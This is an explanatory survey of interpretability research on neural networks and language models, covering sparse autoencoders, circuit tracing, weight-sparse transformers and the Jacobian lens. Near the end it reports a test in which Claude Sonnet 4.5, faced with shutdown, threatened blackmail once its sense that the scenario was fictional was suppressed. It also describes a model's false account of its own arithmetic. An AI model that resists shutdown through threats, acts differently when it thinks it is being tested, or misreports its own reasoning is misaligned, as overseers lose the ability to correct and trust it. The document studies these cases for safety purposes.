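By late 2026, some researchers were giving this work to language models. In November, Takehi and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks directly. For example, it named the game that one network played and repaired a control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. Ahmed points out that the prompt for the game told the model what each input represented, such as obstacles or targets. This gave it a head start that it would not have had from the weights alone.

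*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks, including reading, repairing and writing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working control networks without running them. They could not yet repair language models or distinguish impossible edits from merely hard ones. Impossible edits are a good test because a model that understood a network should know what its weights cannot do. Among models that attempted all the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.535. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 38 tasks and scored 0.568 on them, slightly ahead of Opus, which scored 0.546 on the same tasks.

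In one of Ahmed's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly inferred several properties of a network's input images but mistook the network, which read Japanese characters, for an MNIST network, with 80–85% confidence. The prompt had described the input as colour images, but the model worked out that they were really grey. If the three colour channels always contain the same values, training changes their weights by the same amounts, so the weights can never differ by more than they did at the start. That limit was at most 0.385, and no weights in the network exceeded it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two networks that Ahmed had trained on colour photographs of food stayed within the same limit. The model also correctly inferred that the images had thin strokes on a dark background.

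Ahmed's most telling test used a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual order of the classes puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals in between. Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model correctly grouped these four outputs together, which it could only have learned to do from the weights. But it labelled them as if they were still in the usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. It labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses, so anyone who used its account to predict the network's answers would have expected a picture of a horse to activate the output for trucks.

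## What has and has not been explained in language models, 2022–2026

Language models are much harder to explain than digit networks. They have billions of weights instead of thousands, and because their input is text, nobody can draw a unit's weights as a picture of the shape it detects. They also do many tasks, from translating to writing rhymes, and for most of these nobody has an algorithm to compare with the model's method. Two-digit addition is one of the few exceptions, because schools teach a method for it.

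Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predict one token after another. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. A layer's MLP, a set of hidden units much like those in a digit network, works on one token at a time. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. In a simplified head where everything is a single number, each token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, the current token has a query $q$, and the head adds

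$$\sum_j p_j v_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}$$

to the current token's residual stream. It therefore copies mostly from tokens whose keys match the query. The shares $p_j$, called the attention pattern, change with every text, so the list of weights doesn't show which tokens will affect one another.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

Units in language models tend to be polysemantic, so researchers usually look for features with sparse autoencoders instead. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had identified how Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. But a list of concepts doesn't show how the model uses them, and the list is incomplete. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ with a sum of features, $\text{SAE}(x)$, and there is always some error, $x - \text{SAE}(x)$.

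Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this error in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They tried to predict the error from a weighted sum of the activation's values. They fitted the weights on 150,000 activations and tested them on about 97,000 others.

The test helps separate causes of error. Suppose an activation has two parts, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the autoencoder has a feature for $x_1$ but none for $x_2$. It rebuilds the activation as $(x_1, 0)$, and a weighted sum predicts the error, $(0, x_2)$, perfectly. Now suppose the autoencoder has both features but sets any strength below 0.3 to zero. A strength of 0.2 leaves an error of 0.2, while a strength of 0.5 leaves none, so no weighted sum can predict the error exactly. A larger autoencoder could add the missing feature but might not remove the threshold.

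About half of the error was predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. As the autoencoders grew, the unpredictable part in the middle layers stayed roughly constant if the number of features active at once did not change. Allowing more active features reduced it but made the descriptions longer. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part alone had features that were harder to interpret. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens. Making autoencoders larger may therefore never remove all of the error, although this extrapolates from the sizes that Engels and colleagues tested.

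Putting the rebuilt activations back into the model also makes its predictions worse, and both parts of the error contribute in proportion to their size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that such errors did more damage than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies instead compared the errors with steps from one real activation towards another, and found no excess damage.

### Tracing one answer

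Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to follow the features from a question to an answer. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but do the work of an MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output by way of a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

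$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$ and the $W$ are trained weights. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. Its average error was 21.7%.

They then chose a single prompt, replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and added the error back as fixed numbers. They also froze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls this a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one, which relies on the transcoder's predictions without correcting them. With so much held fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over the active features and errors $s$ before it:

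$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, and the leftover error contributes 0.8. The total input to "say Austin" is then 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4, and labeled features account for 80% of it. The attribution graph is the diagram of all these contributions, with an arrow for each. Errors have only outgoing arrows, because nobody knows where the errors come from.

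Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program therefore prunes the graph, which typically removes 90% of the features and errors and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt because the researchers add an error term to correct any difference, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, they changed features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both a two-step route through "Texas"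 and a direct route to reach "Austin".

In another case, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. When the researchers activated features for a chosen end word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The researchers did not have to guess in advance that such a plan existed, which is an advantage over testing one idea at a time. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for examining features, researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations have collaborated to repeat and extend this work.

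### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are always enough to determine the sum.

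The last-digit path goes through features that act as a lookup table. One of them, for example, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature can't compute a sum directly from separate features for the two numbers. Suppose that a feature is meant to detect sums of 5. Let $u_a$ be the contribution from a first number $a$, $v_b$ the contribution from a second number $b$, and $c$ the bias. Whatever the weights are,

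$$(u_1 + v_4 + c) + (u_2 + v_3 + c) = (u_1 + v_3 + c) + (u_2 + v_4 + c)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The proof that no single unit can detect whether exactly one of two pixels is dark is similar.

The researchers could check their labels for addition features unusually well because they could run all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling these features from examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. Most things a language model does have no such complete list of inputs, so similar mistakes in other graphs would be harder to catch.

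The lookup feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. For this journal, the year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as the explanation worked out on plain sums had predicted.

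The researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 contained the same addition features as before.

Some of the experiments on this sum are weaker evidence against carrying than they seem. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The school method would also give 98, since 9 + 9 carries a 1. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which fits neither method, because 6 + 6 would end in 2. A better test was to suppress the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which spread the model's answers over a range of only about 5. Someone using the school method who lost track of the last digits would not know whether to carry, and could answer anywhere in the 80s or 90s.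 The graph leaves out enough of the model that an additional carrying step remains possible, but the steps it shows are enough to reach 95 without one.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, but it learns to add by being corrected on its answers, so its explanation need not match its method. Here the gap between doing a task and explaining it lies inside a single system, which can produce a clear, correct algorithm for addition that apparently isn't the one it uses.

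*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares the addition case with experiments in which people give fictitious reasons for their own choices. A model's account of its own method therefore needs the same checks as a person's.

### How much the graphs leave out

The addition case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are a biased sample, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter estimate is subjective, since nobody has a formal standard for what counts as satisfying.

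Ameisen and colleagues divide reverse engineering a model into four steps: splitting it into parts, describing the parts, working out how they interact, and testing the result. They refer readers to Sharkey and colleagues for a detailed account of the approach. Researchers face obstacles at every step.

The split is incomplete because of the errors. In one test, the model refused a request for malware that was typed in a mix of upper and lower case. Almost everything in the graph for the mixed-case words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused. To measure the errors more generally, they ran an 18-layer model with only the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLPs. This replacement was far from a working copy. Its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases, though agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because the test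 left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

Descriptions become difficult when features are too specific. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand makes the graph readable, but the result depends partly on who groups them.

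The interactions are incomplete because the graphs treat attention patterns as given. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It leaves out how an attention head finds the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", a step researchers already knew from smaller models. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in such cases.

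Even a graph with small errors can show the wrong intermediate steps. Suppose "Copenhagen" in layer 1 activates "Denmark" in layer 2, which activates "Danish" in layer 3. If each layer has its own transcoder, describing this takes three active features. A cross-layer transcoder can do it with one, because its "Copenhagen" feature can write the outputs of all three layers. Training penalises active features, so it favours the one-feature version, which reproduces the outputs equally well. But someone using the resulting graph would wrongly expect "Danish" to stay active if "Denmark" were switched off.

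*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a small artificial model whose true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk in a prompt about capital cities, where a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features was reduced to features in the first layer.

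Tests that change a feature can catch such mistakes, but they are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changes in the local replacement model with the effects of the same changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew over the following layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable. Most published tests change a whole group of features and check only whether the effect goes in the expected direction.

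### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret in the first place, as Pearce and colleagues did with their bilinear digit network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many units.

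They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many units and channels as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Each circuit could do its task with everything else held at its average value, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

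One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections. An early MLP computes two numbers for the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first number as the key and the other as the value. Suppose that the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at two other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark. The opening mark's share of the attention is

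$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^0 + e^0} \approx 0.99$$

so the head's output is about +0.99, and the model predicts a double mark. If the opening mark is single, the value is −1 and the output is about −0.99. A person can follow this algorithm and understand why it works, and it includes the attention step that attribution graphs leave out.

In a harder task, the model had to decide whether to close one square bracket or two at the end of a list. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the method works. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close only one bracket.

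The real model did make this mistake on long lists. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake, as the explanation also predicted. This is a strong result because the researchers used their analysis of a circuit to predict errors on new kinds of input, and ordinary transformers of similar ability, which they had not analyzed, also failed on long lists.

The explanations still cover only small parts of a network. The researchers worked through only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main parts and the rest of the network. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things.

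Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Among models of the same size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Enlarging a model without adding nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

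They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test on when to write a colon worked less well. Both results are preliminary, and they show that the two models store some information in matching ways, but not that they use the same circuits.

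*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. The figure for nonzero weights is more informative, because when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the zeros make up nearly all of any total that includes them.

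### Concepts that a model can put into words

Anthropic's next method, in 2026, left the connections between features aside and looked for concepts that a model could state if asked. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both for the current token $t$ and for later tokens $t'$. They averaged these slopes over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

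$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing a token gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. The averaging is important because an activation's effects depend on context. In a question about how many legs an animal has, the activation for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely, but in most other contexts it doesn't. Averaging leaves mainly its tendency to make the model say "spider".

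For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, and the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency, so several different computations evidently use the same representation.

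The J-space, the researchers' name for the activity that the lens can describe, makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment, according to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026). When the researchers removed the J-space's strongest contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

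In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information it used to write Spanish was therefore at least partly separate from the information it used to name the language.

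This may help explain the false account of carrying. If a model adds using activity outside the J-space, its description of adding has to come from somewhere else. Dehaene and colleagues suggest this connection but say it isn't yet sufficiently documented.

The lens also has limits as an explanation. It handles only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. More importantly, it identifies intermediate results, such as "spider" between "spins webs" and "8", without showing how the weights compute them. Identifying them is still more than anyone could do for most steps in a digit network.

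### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these partial successes. Some still want to reverse-engineer whole models. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They hope that ordinary models use the same kinds of circuit, so that a catalogue of the circuits in readable models would show researchers what to look for in ordinary ones. Sparse and ordinary models make the same mistake on long lists, which is modest evidence that they use similar circuits.

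The best argument for aiming at complete explanations comes from safety. A partial method can find a dangerous mechanism, but it can't show that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and that a method would detect it a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

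If a method would detect a problem 99% of the time, finding none lowers the chance that one exists to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that using their own graphs to look for problems and finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, turned with his colleagues to partial explanations that serve a practical purpose. The argument is that many useful questions can be answered without a full explanation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may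 have disturbed other things too, but it gave Anthropic good reason to doubt what the original test had shown, without anyone having to explain the rest of the network first. Nanda later independently repeated some of the J-space research on a model with public weights.

The two aims overlap in practice. Gao and colleagues also propose training sparse models to match ordinary ones on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, because explaining a frontier model in full would take too many resources. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can test an existing idea, but argue that their graphs are most useful for finding ideas nobody would have guessed.

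Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a short mechanistic account of such models exists. Their commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* appeared in AI Frontiers in May 2025, and work on circuits such as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites it. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from researchers who trace circuits. Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Even a pruned graph for one short prompt can contain tens of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Lillicrap and Kording raised this possibility in 2019, before any of these measurements existed.

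The quotation circuit is a good reply for single behaviours, since nine connections are enough to describe it, but a weaker one for whole models. A complete account of a model would need a very large number of such descriptions, and many of the connections between them would remain. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of an explanation a person must be able to hold in mind. A complete explanation could be too long for anyone to read and still be useful to someone who looks up one behaviour at a time, or to a program that checks all of it.

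No one has yet produced such an explanation for an ordinary language model, even a small one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, proposes developing its methods on sparse models now and applying them to ordinary models once researchers can divide the weights of ordinary models into readable parts.
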